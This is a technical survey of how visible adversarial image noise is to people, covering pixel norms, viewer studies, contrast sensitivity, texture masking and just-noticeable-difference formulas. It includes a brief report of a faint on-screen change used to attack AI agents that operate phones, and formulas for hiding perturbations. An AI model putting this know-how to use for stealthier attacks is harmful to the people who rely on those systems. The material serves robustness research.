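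To and colleagues then tested differences that people could see clearly. Observers rated how different two photographs looked when, for example, an object had changed colour, moved, or both. Over 704 sets of pictures, the exponent that best fit the ratings was 2.84. With that exponent, two separate changes rated 20 each should be rated about 25.5 together, compared with 40 if the ratings were added and 20 if only the larger one counted.

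The usual explanation is probability summation. If a viewer has a 30% chance of noticing each of two faint stripes, and the chances are independent, the viewer will notice at least one of them 51% of the time. Each added part raises the chance of noticing something, but by less than the one before. *Seeing and Hearing a Word* notes that researchers generally attribute the typical exponent of 3.5 to this effect. The explanation is debated, according to To and colleagues, and *Area summation in human vision at and above detection threshold* instead models the results by adding up contrast over an area at least seven stripes wide.

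The similar exponents suggest that L3 roughly captures how visibility grows with the number of changed pixels, but they don't make it a model of human vision. Vision models usually apply the exponent to the responses of many detectors, each tuned to a place, a direction and a spatial frequency, so the arrangement of a pattern affects the sum. L3 applies it to raw pixel changes and, like L2, gives a pattern and its shuffled copy the same value.

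### Limits of the experiment

Sen and colleagues used only three photographs, and eight of the ten changes were artificial. No ordinary attack fades the whole picture or draws a box around its centre. These two changes were useful for testing a claim about all possible changes, because one exception disproves it. They are weaker evidence of how badly the norms do on the noise that attackers produce. The estimate that L3 is best depends heavily on the patterns chosen, and another set could favour a different exponent.

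Participants also had to remember the original, although they could look at it again. They knew that a change was coming and saw it grow step by step. A dot that suddenly appears may draw the eye more than a slow loss of contrast, so the method may have made fading harder to notice. Someone who sees only the altered picture would have no original to compare it with.

### The case for keeping pixel norms

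The best argument for pixel norms is that they are exact. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that a defence against adversarial images needs a precise statement of what the attacker may do, because otherwise nobody could show that the defence fails. "No value may change by more than 8 levels" is precise, and other researchers can test it. "The change must be invisible" is precise only if it also specifies the viewers, the screen and the viewing time. A pixel limit is also easy to enforce. PGD enforces it after every step, and the software in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* also checks the finished 8-bit picture.

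Carlini and colleagues admit that this kind of limit is narrow and doesn't match real threats well. A model that withstands small pixel changes may still fail against other attacks. But they argue that a model that can't withstand them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. This argument doesn't depend on whether people can see the noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly states that neither L2 nor L-infinity models human perception perfectly, but both define the threat explicitly.

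Norms also take little computation. Wang and Bovik count one multiplication and two additions per value for MSE, and its smooth formula makes it easy for software to minimise. An attack may need to compare pictures thousands of times, which is too often to ask a person. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, partly solved this by showing a person small groups of altered pictures and building each new group from the ones the person chose as closest to the original. About ten questions were enough to find a picture that misled the classifier. But they worked with small pictures such as handwritten digits, and testing thousands of photographs this way would still take a lot of people's time.

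*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects that a small budget rules out many changes an attacker could make, while a large one does not show whether people would recognise the same content. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that rankings of defences also depend on the chosen budget. When they moved away from the usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five places. They recommend testing each model over a range of perturbation sizes and under L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity, since a model that resists evenly spread noise may be weak against a few large changes.

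A norm also leaves attackers a lot of freedom in how they distribute the changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, studied attacks with a limit on L1, the total size of all the changes. Their limit for ImageNet pictures is 5,100 steps, enough to change 20 values from 0 to 255 or 5,100 values by one step each. Such attacks tend to make a few very large changes. When they also limited each change to 4 steps, the success rate of one attack on a standard classifier fell only from 89% to 85%, while its largest changes shrank by about 97%. Across 18 combinations of attack and model, limits of at most 32 steps per change preserved a median of 97% of the original success. They also measured lower LPIPS scores in some cases, but do not claim that the noise is invisible.

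Budgets work best for comparing versions of one attack. In Shah and colleagues' study of pose estimation, raising the budget made the noise more visible and more annoying, as expected when the type of pattern stays the same. Comparing different attacks by budget is much less reliable. Zhao and colleagues showed ten people 40 pictures altered by four attacks, all with a budget of 16 steps, and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered. People picked 84% of the pictures from AnyAttack but only about 30% of those from Zhao and colleagues' own attack. Since every picture was altered and everyone had to pick half, these figures rank the attacks but don't measure how often people would notice each one.

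## Noise spread evenly and noise concentrated in places

Two attacks with the same budget can differ a lot in how often people pick out their pictures. One possible reason is that some noise gathers in a few places while other noise covers the whole picture. Papers often describe this as "irregular" against "uniform" noise, but "uniform" has at least four meanings, each with its own opposite:

- **Equal strength everywhere.** Grain that moves every value up or down by 4 steps is as strong over the sky as over a face. The opposite is noise that is stronger in some places than in others.
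- **A repeating pattern.** Stripes and checkerboards repeat at a fixed spacing, and film grain doesn't.
- **A constant shift.** Adding 4 to every value changes the whole picture by the same amount in the same direction. In the opposite case, the size or direction varies from pixel to pixel.
- **Random values from a uniform distribution.** Software picks each change at random, and every value between, say, −4 and +4 is equally likely. A common alternative is a bell curve, which produces many small changes and a few large ones.

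This section covers only whether the strength of the noise is even across the picture, whatever its pattern. Random grain can be equally strong all over despite having no regular pattern, and stripes that repeat regularly can be concentrated in one corner.

### Comparing the error tile by tile

All noise looks uneven close up, because neighbouring pixels change by different amounts. To compare the noise in different parts of a picture, one can cut it into tiles and calculate the MSE in each.

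Suppose noise gives a grey picture of 256 by 256 pixels an MSE of 16, and the picture is divided into sixteen tiles of 64 by 64 pixels. If the noise is spread evenly, every tile has an MSE of 16 and a PSNR of 36.1 decibels. If all the noise is in one tile, that tile has an MSE of 256 and a PSNR of 24.0 decibels, and the other fifteen are unchanged.

| Arrangement | PSNR of the whole picture | PSNR of the worst tile |
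|---|---|---|
| Every value changed by 4 steps | 36.1 | 36.1 |
| 4,096 changes of 16 steps, scattered at random | 36.1 | about 36 |
| The same 4,096 changes filling one tile | 36.1 | 24.0 |
| The same square of noise, lying across four tiles | 36.1 | 30.1 |

Dividing the highest tile MSE by the average tile MSE gives a simple measure of how concentrated the noise is. With sixteen tiles, the ratio ranges from 1, when the noise is spread evenly across tiles, to 16, when it is all in one tile.

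The last row of the table shows a weakness of fixed tiles. The noise is the same as in the row above, but it measures as weaker because the grid splits it across four tiles. Sliding the tile across the picture and keeping the worst result avoids this. Tile size also matters, because a one-pixel tile only finds the largest change and a tile as big as the picture gives the ordinary PSNR. In Zhang and colleagues' laboratory set-up, 64 pixels covered a little under 2 degrees of the visual field, which is roughly the area that people see most sharply at any moment.

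Scattered specks count as even by this measure because each tile contains about the same amount of noise. Shirian and colleagues instead use effective support, the squared L1 norm divided by the squared L2 norm, which estimates how many values carry most of the noise. It is 65,536 for the grain in the first row and 4,096 for each of the other three, so it distinguishes sparse noise from dense noise but does not depend on where the noise is.

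Attackers can succeed more often by concentrating their noise. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) describes an attack that moves a fixed amount of noise towards the parts of a picture that matter most to the model. Without this step, the most important tenth of locations in ImageNet pictures received 10.5% of the noise, close to an even share. Raising that share to 24.5% made the noise there nearly three times as strong as elsewhere and increased the attack's success rate from 24% to 43%. Raising the share slightly further, to 25.7%, lowered the success rate to 41%.

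### Why the worst place counts most

A viewer needs to see a change in only one place to know that the picture is different. Faint noise spread evenly over the picture may stay below the visible limit, while the same total error concentrated in one tile is far above it.

People also rate a picture lower than its average quality would suggest when a small region looks terrible and the rest looks fine, as Wang and Shang (2006) note in *Spatial Pooling Strategies for Perceptual Image Quality Assessment*. They used compressed, blurred and noisy photographs that viewers had already rated to test scores that give bad places more weight. One score averaged the size of the change at every pixel, and others first raised each change to a power so that large changes counted for more.

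With a power of 8, the rank correlation with viewers' ratings rose by 0.064 on average. It rose from 0.90 to 0.96 on one set of compressed pictures but stayed at about 0.98 on pictures with evenly spread random noise. Extra weight therefore helped only where the damage varied from place to place.

This evidence is indirect, because the power gives more weight to large changes wherever they are. Wang and Shang used SSIM to score each place and gave the worst places more weight. This improved the predictions by at most 0.005, and very heavy weighting made them worse.

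Concentrated noise can also have a visible border, like the faded box on Sen and colleagues' panda. A small change that matches its surroundings is much harder to find. In *TID2008*, Ponomarenko, Lukin and colleagues copied 15-by-15-pixel fragments over others a few pixels away, and repeated this until the PSNR fell to a chosen level. In an example at 27 decibels, they found it difficult even to locate the changes without the original.

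People look at some parts of a picture more than others, especially faces and eyes. *GANs-NQM* (2019), a paper on judging the quality of computer-generated views, notes that flaws in such regions annoy people much more than flaws in inconspicuous places. Sen and colleagues' result with the cat's eyes is consistent with this.

People can also miss concentrated noise if it is faint and they have no reason to look there. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) tested a low-contrast change at the top of a phone app's screen, part of an attack on AI agents that operate phones. Of 186 people shown screenshots, 88.7% reported nothing unusual. The others mentioned things such as a missing back button, but none noticed the change. Even after the researchers said where to look, 37.1% couldn't see it, and about 21.5% could see it only after brightening or enlarging the picture. Nine other people used the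 app on their own phones, and none noticed it.

Some people could see the change once they knew where it was, so part of the effect came from a lack of attention. But many couldn't see it at all, so the experiment doesn't show that stronger noise in the same place would go unnoticed.

### Viewer ratings of noise on faces

The largest viewer test of this question comes from Huang, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks*. They attacked programs that detect manipulated faces, and compared three kinds of noise:

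- **Image-specific noise**, made for one picture in 20 steps. Each step followed the gradient itself, where FGSM and PGD use only its sign, so some pixels changed much more than others.
- **Universal noise**, one pattern for many pictures, made without any training images.
- **Random noise** from a uniform distribution.

The image-specific and universal noise had a limit of 2.5 steps per value.

A web page showed evaluators a clean picture beside its noisy version, and they rated the loss of quality on a five-point scale, where 5 meant the least loss. There were 300 randomly chosen pairs for each kind of noise, and another 300 in which both pictures were the same clean one. The pairs came in sets of 21, and each person could rate up to five sets. The 775 evaluators gave 39,680 scores, or about 33 per pair.

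The table lists the mean ratings with the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of MSE. The ranges cover the study's three collections of faces, and the PSNR is calculated from the RMSE.

| Noise | Mean rating | RMSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean picture twice) | 4.49 | 0 | – |
| Random | 4.39 | 2.17 | 41.4 |
| Universal | 4.21 | 2.05–2.16 | 41.4–41.9 |
| Image-specific | 3.45 | 1.27–1.50 | 44.6–46.1 |

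People took off about half a point even when the two pictures were identical, so 4.49 is the baseline. Random noise scored 0.10 below that, universal noise 0.28 below and image-specific noise 1.04 below. Huang and colleagues conclude that the universal noise is visually negligible. They report only averages, so it isn't clear how much scores varied between pictures or viewers.

PSNR ranks the types of noise in the opposite order from viewers. The image-specific noise had the smallest error by about 3 to 5 decibels, but viewers rated it worst. The noise strengths weren't matched, but the mismatch favoured the image-specific noise, so its rating would probably have been even lower at equal error.

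Huang and colleagues attribute the lower rating to "local but condensed distortions" and suggest that future attacks should keep their noise locally smooth. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure how concentrated each kind of noise was. The image-specific noise also had a different pattern and depended on the content of each picture. Any of these differences could have lowered its rating.

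If no value can move by more than 2.5 steps, an RMSE of 1.27 requires at least a quarter of the values to change, so the noise was not all in one small spot either. This assumes the study calculated RMSE in the usual way, which it may not have. Random noise drawn evenly from −2.5 to 2.5 would have an RMSE of about 1.4, but the table gives 2.17, so either the random noise had a wider range than the other two kinds or the study calculated RMSE differently.

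Universal noise still cut the detector's accuracy from 92% to 3% on the kinds of faces Huang and colleagues made it for, while random noise cut accuracy only to 81%. On other kinds of faces, the detector was 58% accurate with universal noise. Image-specific noise cut accuracy to zero, but viewers rated the resulting pictures worse.

### Sign noise and optimised noise in 2015

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) also compared even and uneven noise in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, but did not test it on viewers. They misled three image classifiers with two methods. The first used the sign of the gradient, like FGSM, and spread its noise evenly. The second used L-BFGS optimisation to search for the smallest noise that would mislead the classifier, and this noise gathered on the object in the photograph.

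They then estimated when each kind of noise became visible:

| Noise | Average change at the threshold (steps) | Largest change at the threshold (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Sign noise, evenly spread | 15 | 15 |
| Optimised noise, concentrated on the object | 15 | 100 |

Luo and colleagues set these thresholds by looking through a few hundred altered pictures themselves. They call the numbers rough estimates that depend heavily on the picture and the classifier. They may also have used a different criterion for the optimised noise, since they describe it as slightly visible at its threshold in almost all cases.

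Taken at face value, the thresholds don't suggest that even noise is harder to see. The sign noise and the optimised noise became visible at the same average change, although single values in the optimised noise could change by nearly seven times as much. Uneven noise has a larger squared error than even noise with the same average change, so the optimised noise had a lower PSNR at its threshold than the sign noise, whose PSNR was 24.6 decibels.

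A threshold of 15 steps for sign noise also looks too high. In the study by Xu and colleagues, participants picked out the altered photograph most of the time when the noise was limited to 8 steps. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* shows a picture in which noise limited to 4 steps is visible in flat areas such as sea or sky.

The study is more useful for explaining why attacks concentrate their noise. Luo and colleagues kept only the noise inside a box around the object, and AlexNet, one of the three classifiers, did about as badly as it had with all the noise. When they kept only the noise in the background, its accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher. Noise on the object causes most of the loss in accuracy, and people also tend to look at the object.

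### Is evenly spread noise more acceptable?

How evenly spread noise compares with concentrated noise depends partly on how the amount of noise is measured. Suppose an attacker may change a grey picture of 256 by 256 pixels by 65,536 steps in total. Changing 4,096 pixels by 16 steps each gives a PSNR of 36.1 decibels, while changing every pixel by one step gives 48.1 decibels. If two patterns match in L1, the evenly spread one therefore has a smaller squared error, in this example by a factor of 16.

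This affects the most controlled recent comparison, in which Shirian and colleagues made concentrated and spread-out noise for the same ImageNet pictures with nearly the same L1. In one attack, limiting each change to 4 steps cut the typical largest change from 117 steps to 4 and raised the effective support from 215 values to 1,770. Based on the effective support, L2 fell by a factor of about 2.9, raising PSNR by roughly 9 decibels.

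In a separate ImageNet test of the same attack, LPIPS fell by 68% with the 4-step limit, and DISTS, a similar learned distance that compares structure and texture, fell by 62%. Some of that improvement may come from the smaller squared error. Shirian and colleagues didn't test the improvement with viewers.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, conclude the opposite, that localised noise is less perceptible. They confined three attacks to a central region of 50 ImageNet pictures and shrank the region in stages. In the smallest region, the average change over the whole picture was 94% lower for FGSM, 70% lower for PGD and 60% lower for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

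But that average falls automatically when most of the picture is untouched. FGSM moves each value by a fixed amount, so its 94% drop suggests that the smallest region covered only about 6% of the picture. PGD's average fell by only 70%, so its noise inside the region must have been nearly five times as strong as before. The Carlini-Wagner noise must have been about six times as strong. PSNR hardly changed for either attack. In Reddy and Gujral's figures, the range of PGD's changes also grew almost fourfold. They didn't test viewers, and a lower average is weak evidence of whether people would notice the stronger noise in the middle.

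Viewers have compared spread-out and concentrated damage at about the same PSNR, though not with adversarial noise. In *TID2008*, Ponomarenko and colleagues replaced parts of photographs with flat coloured blocks of 32 by 32 pixels. One version had sixteen blocks that differed only slightly in colour from what they covered, and others had eight, four or two blocks with increasingly different colours. People saw two damaged versions with the original and chose the one that differed less from it. They preferred two strong blocks to sixteen weak ones, even in an example where the two-block version had the lower PSNR, 25.9 against 26.5 decibels.

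Ponomarenko, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Image database TID2013*, repeated the test with a larger collection and again found that the total area of the blocks mattered more than their contrast. They suggest this is because blocks hide part of the picture. The result may not carry over to faint noise, which doesn't hide anything. Both versions were also concentrated to some degree, since even sixteen blocks covered only about 8% of the photograph.

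The block results and the face ratings are consistent if spreading noise evenly helps mainly when the noise is faint. Spreading faint noise out can keep it below the visible limit everywhere. If the noise is strong enough to see wherever it is, spreading it out spoils more of the picture, and people may prefer damage in a small area. The noise in the face study was fainter, with a PSNR above 41 decibels, compared with about 26 for the blocks.

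Evenly spread noise is unacceptable at some strengths. In *Perception Matters* (2020), FGSM noise on computer-generated faces left texture-like marks that were easy to spot on both the face and the background after zooming in. Concentrated noise may also catch people's attention without annoying them much. The face study can't separate noticing the noise from being annoyed by it, because it measured only how much worse people thought the noisy picture looked.

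## Fine grain, coarse blotches and repeating patterns

Two perturbations can have the same budget, the same PSNR and the same strength in every part of a picture, yet one may look like film grain and the other like faint clouds. How easily people see them then depends on how coarse the pattern is and whether it repeats.

### How coarse a pattern people see best

Vision scientists measure how the visibility of a pattern depends on its fineness by showing people soft-edged stripes on a plain grey background. They describe the stripes by spatial frequency, the number of light-dark pairs that fit into one degree of the viewer's visual field. A thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees. They lower the contrast until the viewer can no longer see the stripes. At a contrast of 2%, the light stripes are 2% brighter than the background and the dark ones 2% darker. Sensitivity is 1 divided by the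 lowest visible contrast, so if that contrast is 2%, the sensitivity is 50. A graph of sensitivity against spatial frequency is called the contrast sensitivity function.

Wuerger, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *Spatio-chromatic contrast sensitivity under mesopic and photopic light levels*, measured contrast sensitivity in about 20 people. A small striped patch appeared in one of four places on a screen, and people had as long as they liked to say where. The table gives the lowest visible contrast for brightness patterns, calculated from the curve the study fitted to its results at 200 candelas per square metre, about as bright as a white page on a monitor.

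| Cycles per degree | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest visible contrast | 3.8% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

People saw the stripes best at 1 to 2 cycles per degree. Other work puts the peak a little higher. *Edges and gradients in lightness illusions* gives 3 cycles per degree for the measurements Campbell and Robson made in the 1960s, and *Beauty and the beholder* gives an average near 4, with individual peaks between 2 and 6. Part of the difference probably comes from the size of the patches. Wuerger and colleagues shrank the patches as the stripes got finer, so that each patch always showed the same number of stripes, and small patches are harder to see. In a follow-up with 11 people, doubling a patch's area lowered the minimum contrast they could see by 18% to 28%.

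On a typical screen, a contrast of 2% means moving a middle grey of 128 up and down by about one step, which is small by the standards of adversarial attacks. Stripes that use a full budget of 8 steps would have about seven times the lowest visible contrast. These limits apply to a plain background. Strong texture in a photograph can hide the same stripes, an effect called contrast masking.

### Coloured patterns

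Sensitivity to colour has no such peak. Between 0.5 and 2 cycles per degree, the fitted sensitivity to brightness nearly doubles, while sensitivity to red-green patterns falls by more than half and to yellow-violet ones by two thirds. Mullen (1985), in *The contrast sensitivity of human colour vision to red-green and blue-yellow chromatic gratings*, found that people see colour stripes better than brightness stripes only below 0.5 cycles per degree, and that they cannot make out colour stripes finer than 11 or 12 cycles per degree.

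People easily notice coarse changes such as broad tints. Fine coloured speckle tends to look colourless, and people see it mainly as differences in brightness.

Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, found a much higher limit for colour. They moved a screen towards and away from 18 people to find the finest visible pattern at high contrast. The average limit was 94 pixels per degree for brightness, 89 for red-green and 53 for yellow-violet. One cycle needs two pixels, so the red-green limit is about 44 cycles per degree, nearly four times Mullen's. Mullen had carefully matched the two colours in brightness, but Ashraf and colleagues deliberately didn't adjust the colours for each viewer, so small differences in brightness may have helped people see the pattern. Coloured noise on an ordinary screen has such differences too.

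### Enlarging the picture

Suppose someone looks at a 512 by 512 pixel picture from four times its height, such as a 15 cm picture from 60 cm away. The picture covers about 14 degrees, or 36 pixels per degree, so the finest possible grain has a spatial frequency of 18 cycles per degree. Alternating lighter and darker bands, each 8 pixels wide, repeat every 16 pixels. Their spatial frequency is 2.2 cycles per degree, close to the peak of contrast sensitivity.

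| Viewing distance, in picture heights | Pixels per degree | Finest grain (cycles per degree) | 8-pixel bands (cycles per degree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72 | 36 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 36 | 18 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0.6 |

Doubling the size of the picture while staying in the same seat moves the viewer down one row. After two doublings, the finest grain is at about 5 cycles per degree, where people see well. The bands have moved past peak sensitivity to 0.6 cycles per degree, but they remain visible because sensitivity falls slowly on the coarse side. Enlarging the picture therefore exposes fine grain much more than coarse bands.

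At a viewing distance of four picture heights, the curve fitted by Wuerger and colleagues gives a lowest visible contrast of about 2% for the bands and 29% for the finest grain. The 29% is probably too high. The curve is based on stripes of up to 6 cycles per degree, while the finest grain is at 18. The curve also predicts that people see nothing at 47 cycles per degree, even at full contrast, but Ashraf and colleagues measured 47 as the average limit for seeing brightness patterns. A full-contrast pattern of single pixels would disappear only beyond ten picture heights, but faint noise disappears at a much shorter distance.

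### Why a repeating pattern can stand out

Random grain mixes patterns of every coarseness and direction, and only a small part of it falls in the range people see best. Suppose every pixel in the 512-pixel picture goes up or down by 4 steps at random. Viewed from four picture heights away, about 1.6% of the squared error is in patterns between 1.5 and 3 cycles per degree. Those patterns alone would change the pixels by about half a step.

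Vertical bands 8 pixels wide, alternately 4 steps up and 4 steps down, have the same MSE of 16 as the grain and are just as evenly spread. But 81% of their squared error comes from a single set of stripes at 2.2 cycles per degree, which changes the pixels by about 3.6 steps. In the range of spatial frequencies people see best, the bands are seven times as strong as the grain.

People can find regular stripes even in much stronger grain. *Levelt’s laws do not predict perception when luminance- and contrast-modulated stimuli compete* describes stripes mixed with random black and white grain at 20% contrast. Stripes at 4% contrast were about twice as strong as viewers needed to detect them, and stripes at 20% were about 11 times as strong, so the limit was around 2%, a tenth of the grain's contrast. The grain kept changing during the experiment, which probably helped viewers by letting them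 average it out over time. The advantage may be smaller in a still picture.

A repeating pattern can also be harder to see than random grain if its spacing is fine enough. A chequerboard of single pixels, each 4 steps up or down, has a spatial frequency of 25 cycles per degree when viewed from four picture heights away, and it adds nothing near the frequencies the eye is most sensitive to. But the same pattern may be obvious on another screen, because enlarging the picture makes the squares visible and software that resizes it slightly can turn them into broad bands.

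### Separate limits for coarse and fine noise

Common attacks put most of their noise in high frequencies, according to *MANI-Pure* (2025), but coarse noise can work nearly as well. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD at a budget of 8/255 succeeded on 79% of 400 samples when limited to coarse patterns and on 82% when limited to fine ones. An attacker can therefore choose the scale of the noise for other reasons, such as how visible it is.

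Deng and Karam (2020), in *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, replaced the single budget with a separate limit for each scale. Their method divides the noise into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 patterns ranging from a flat tint to fine checks. A model of the just noticeable difference, which accounts for screen brightness and viewing distance, sets the limit for each pattern. They then loosened the limits for fine patterns because they found that this strengthened the attack without making the noise much easier to see.

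The limits are only as reliable as the assumed viewing distance, for example 60 cm. If someone enlarges the picture, the fine patterns that were given looser limits move towards the pattern sizes people see best.

*Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes how noise looks at each scale when a single pattern is meant to fool a model on many photographs. Coarse noise generally causes only colour artefacts, for example on the ground in a landscape. Medium noise contains more spirals, and fine noise is sparser but intense in places. The fine and medium textures were harder to see and showed up mainly in close-ups.

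*DASH* (2025) describes two other attacks that avoid coarse changes. SSAH penalises them, and AdvDrop removes fine detail from the picture instead of adding noise. Removing detail leaves no grain in a smooth sky, but removing too much can soften textures.

### Noise that has to survive resizing

Shrinking a picture averages away fine noise, which is a problem for people who add noise to their photographs so that face-recognition software can't learn from them. The software usually cuts out each face and resizes it before training. If it shrinks a face from 200 pixels wide to 112, only patterns that repeat every 3.6 pixels or more survive. Seen from four heights away, as in the earlier example, these are the patterns below about 10 cycles per degree, which include the range that people see best.

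Oh, Park and Lee (2026), in *Unlearnable Faces*, designed noise to survive cropping and resizing by simulating both steps while computing it. This raised the share of the noise's energy in the range that survives from 33% to 93%. They then trained a recogniser on resized faces and tested it on new, unaltered photographs. It identified people 72.8% of the time when the training faces were ordinary pictures, 37.0% when they carried an older kind of fine noise (UE), and 6.8% when they carried the new noise (LPID).

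They also compared how much each method altered the pictures:

| Method | Texture of the noise | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UE | Fine grain | 32.9 | 0.912 | 0.104 |
| LPID | Coarse structure | 32.7 | 0.917 | 0.161 |
| LSP | Fine grain | 31.3 | 0.867 | 0.252 |

UE and LPID have nearly the same PSNR, but LPIPS is 55% higher for LPID. This agrees with the contrast sensitivity function, since coarse noise like LPID's should be easier to see than fine noise of the same strength. By SSIM, however, LPID images are slightly closer to the originals than UE images, and LSP has the highest LPIPS of the three although its noise is fine. LSP's noise is also somewhat stronger overall, with changes of up to 44 steps, compared with 8 for the other two.

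Oh and colleagues call all of this noise imperceptible at normal size, but they didn't test this with viewers, so their scores can't show whether people would notice the coarse noise more often than the fine grain. In Xu and colleagues' study, volunteers picked out photographs of faces altered at a budget of 8/255 more than half the time, so the claim needs testing for the fine noise too.

In *Latent Transfer Attack*'s viewer study, eight people mistook 19.0% of the pictures with smooth, coarse noise for originals, compared with 19.2% and 11.5% of the pictures from two attacks that add finer noise. The changes from all three attacks were easy to spot, and smooth noise was not clearly harder to see.

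The strengths weren't matched, though. The smooth noise had a nominal limit of 16 steps, but the attack penalises larger changes without forbidding them. Some changes must have exceeded the limit, because the average PSNR was 22.3 decibels and the lowest possible within 16 steps is 24.0. If the finer attacks kept to the limit, as such attacks normally do, viewers were comparing stronger smooth noise with weaker grain. At equal strength, the smooth noise might have done better.

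### Noise fitted to the picture's own spectrum

IFAP, which Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published in *IEEE Access* in December 2025, adapts its noise to each picture instead of applying one fixed set of limits. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), the method computes noise from the model's gradients, converts it with the discrete cosine transform, and shapes it to follow the original picture's mix of coarse and fine patterns. A close-up of gravel would get more fine noise than a photograph of fog.

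Yoshida and Okuda tested IFAP on house numbers, everyday objects and textures such as terrain and fabric. They introduced a score, Freq_Cossim, that measures how closely the noise's spectrum matches the picture's. IFAP kept more of the original structure and texture than earlier attacks, and its noise better survived JPEG compression and blurring. The university describes the result as more natural-looking, but its evidence consists of computed scores and it mentions no test with viewers.

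Matching the noise's spectrum to the photograph's doesn't necessarily make it harder to see. In most photographs, contrast is highest in the coarse patterns and falls towards the fine ones, so each doubling of spatial frequency holds roughly the same share of the energy. In the 512-pixel example, noise with this spectrum would have about 12% of its squared error between 1.5 and 3 cycles per degree, compared with 1.6% for random grain. At equal PSNR, it would be nearly three times as strong at the frequencies people see best.

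Noise that matches the spectrum of the whole picture could look less suspicious, because a viewer without the original may take it for part of the scene. But the spectrum doesn't show where each texture is, so noise that suits the leaves of a tree may also land on the sky behind it, unless the method separately limits noise in the sky.

### The textures of Glaze, Nightshade and Mist

The tools that artists use to protect their work leave patterns that are more organised than ordinary grain. Glaze makes a version of the artwork in another artistic style, then changes the original so that a model represents it as closer to that version. Its noise is therefore related to the shapes in the artwork. Nightshade uses similar changes to teach an image generator wrong associations, for example by making pictures of dogs resemble cats to the model.

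Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, compared nine artworks with versions protected by Glaze, by Nightshade and by both. The noise followed each artwork's content and ran mostly in the artwork's dominant directions, whereas random grain would run equally in all directions. A drawing full of vertical lines, for instance, would tend to get noise with a vertical texture. The researchers also describe the noise patterns as more regular and predictable than the artworks. The LightShed software uses this regularity to detect and subtract the noise.

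Mist disrupts the step-by-step process by which a generator turns noise into a picture. Martin and colleagues report that it leaves more noticeable artefacts than Glaze, especially at high strength, and that its developers did less testing with users. Martin and colleagues' analysis assumed that the changes made by Glaze and Nightshade were hard to see, and the survey of artists about Glaze didn't test whether people could detect Glaze's changes.

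## Noise hidden in busy parts of the picture

Noise that matches a photograph's overall mix of coarse and fine patterns can still fall on a smooth sky, where it is easy to see. An attacker can avoid this by adding more noise to busy areas such as gravel and less to smooth ones. The worst tile then has a higher error than any tile of an even layer of noise with the same MSE, but people often find the uneven noise harder to see because it is strongest where they notice noise least.

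### Why texture and darkness hide noise

A faint pattern needs more contrast to be visible when it lies on a strong one, just as a crumb is harder to spot on a patterned tablecloth than on a plain one. Vision scientists call this contrast masking. Legge and Foley measured it in 1980 with faint stripes laid over stronger stripes. The effect is greatest when the two patterns have a similar scale and direction, so fine grain is harder to see on sand than broad blotches are.

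In *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) present an attack that favours busy parts of a picture, where changes are harder to see. They show a photograph in which ten altered pixels are hard to find on a cluttered desk, while ten pixels changed by the same amount stand out on a plain black bag. They measure texture by taking the standard deviation of each pixel and its eight neighbours, which is larger when the nine values differ more. To estimate how visible the noise is, they divide each pixel's change by this number and add up the results. A change of 10 steps counts as 5 where the standard deviation is 2, but only as 0.5 where it is 20. The attack then alters the pixels that mislead the model most relative to how visible the change is.

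Brightness also affects how visible noise is. The eye responds to relative differences in light, so a small change is less noticeable on a bright background than on a grey one. At the dark end of the scale, a screen gives off so little light that changing a pixel's value by several steps makes hardly any difference. This effect has limits, since the altered pixels on the black bag in the photograph are still visible.

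### How a just-noticeable-difference map works

A just-noticeable-difference map estimates, for each pixel, the largest change that people can't see. Fernandez, Douze and colleagues (2022) use such a map in *Active Image Indexing*, where they alter pictures slightly so that a search engine can find edited copies later. They compute the noise from a model's gradients, as an attacker would, but use it to help the model.

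The calculation starts with local brightness. If B is the brightness around a pixel on the 0 to 255 scale, the brightness limit L is:

L = 17 · (1 − √(B/127)) + 3, if B is at most 127

L = 3 · (B − 127)/128 + 3, if B is higher

This gives 20 steps on black, 3 on middle grey and 6 on white. The formula is the same as in *GreedyFool* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), an attack that changes a few pixels. Fernandez and colleagues leave out the "+ 3" for dark areas, so their limit falls almost to 0 just below middle grey and jumps to 3 at 127. A plain area slightly darker than middle grey therefore gets hardly any noise.

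Next comes local texture. A standard filter measures G, how sharply the brightness changes at the pixel, and the texture limit T is:

T = 1.84 · G^2.4 / (G² + 676)

On a plain wall G is 0, and so is T. On gravel with a G of 100, T is 10.9 steps.

The map then combines the two limits. Adding them would overstate how much a pixel can hide, since the two effects overlap, so the formula subtracts 30% of the smaller one:

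limit = L + T − 0.3 · min(L, T)

If a wall and a gravel path are both middle grey, the limit is 3 steps for the wall and 3 + 10.9 − 0.9 = 13 steps for the gravel.

Fernandez and colleagues also adjust the limit for each colour. Green contributes most to how bright a pixel looks and blue least, so blue may change about five times as much as green. The last step scales the noise:

noise = α · limit · pattern

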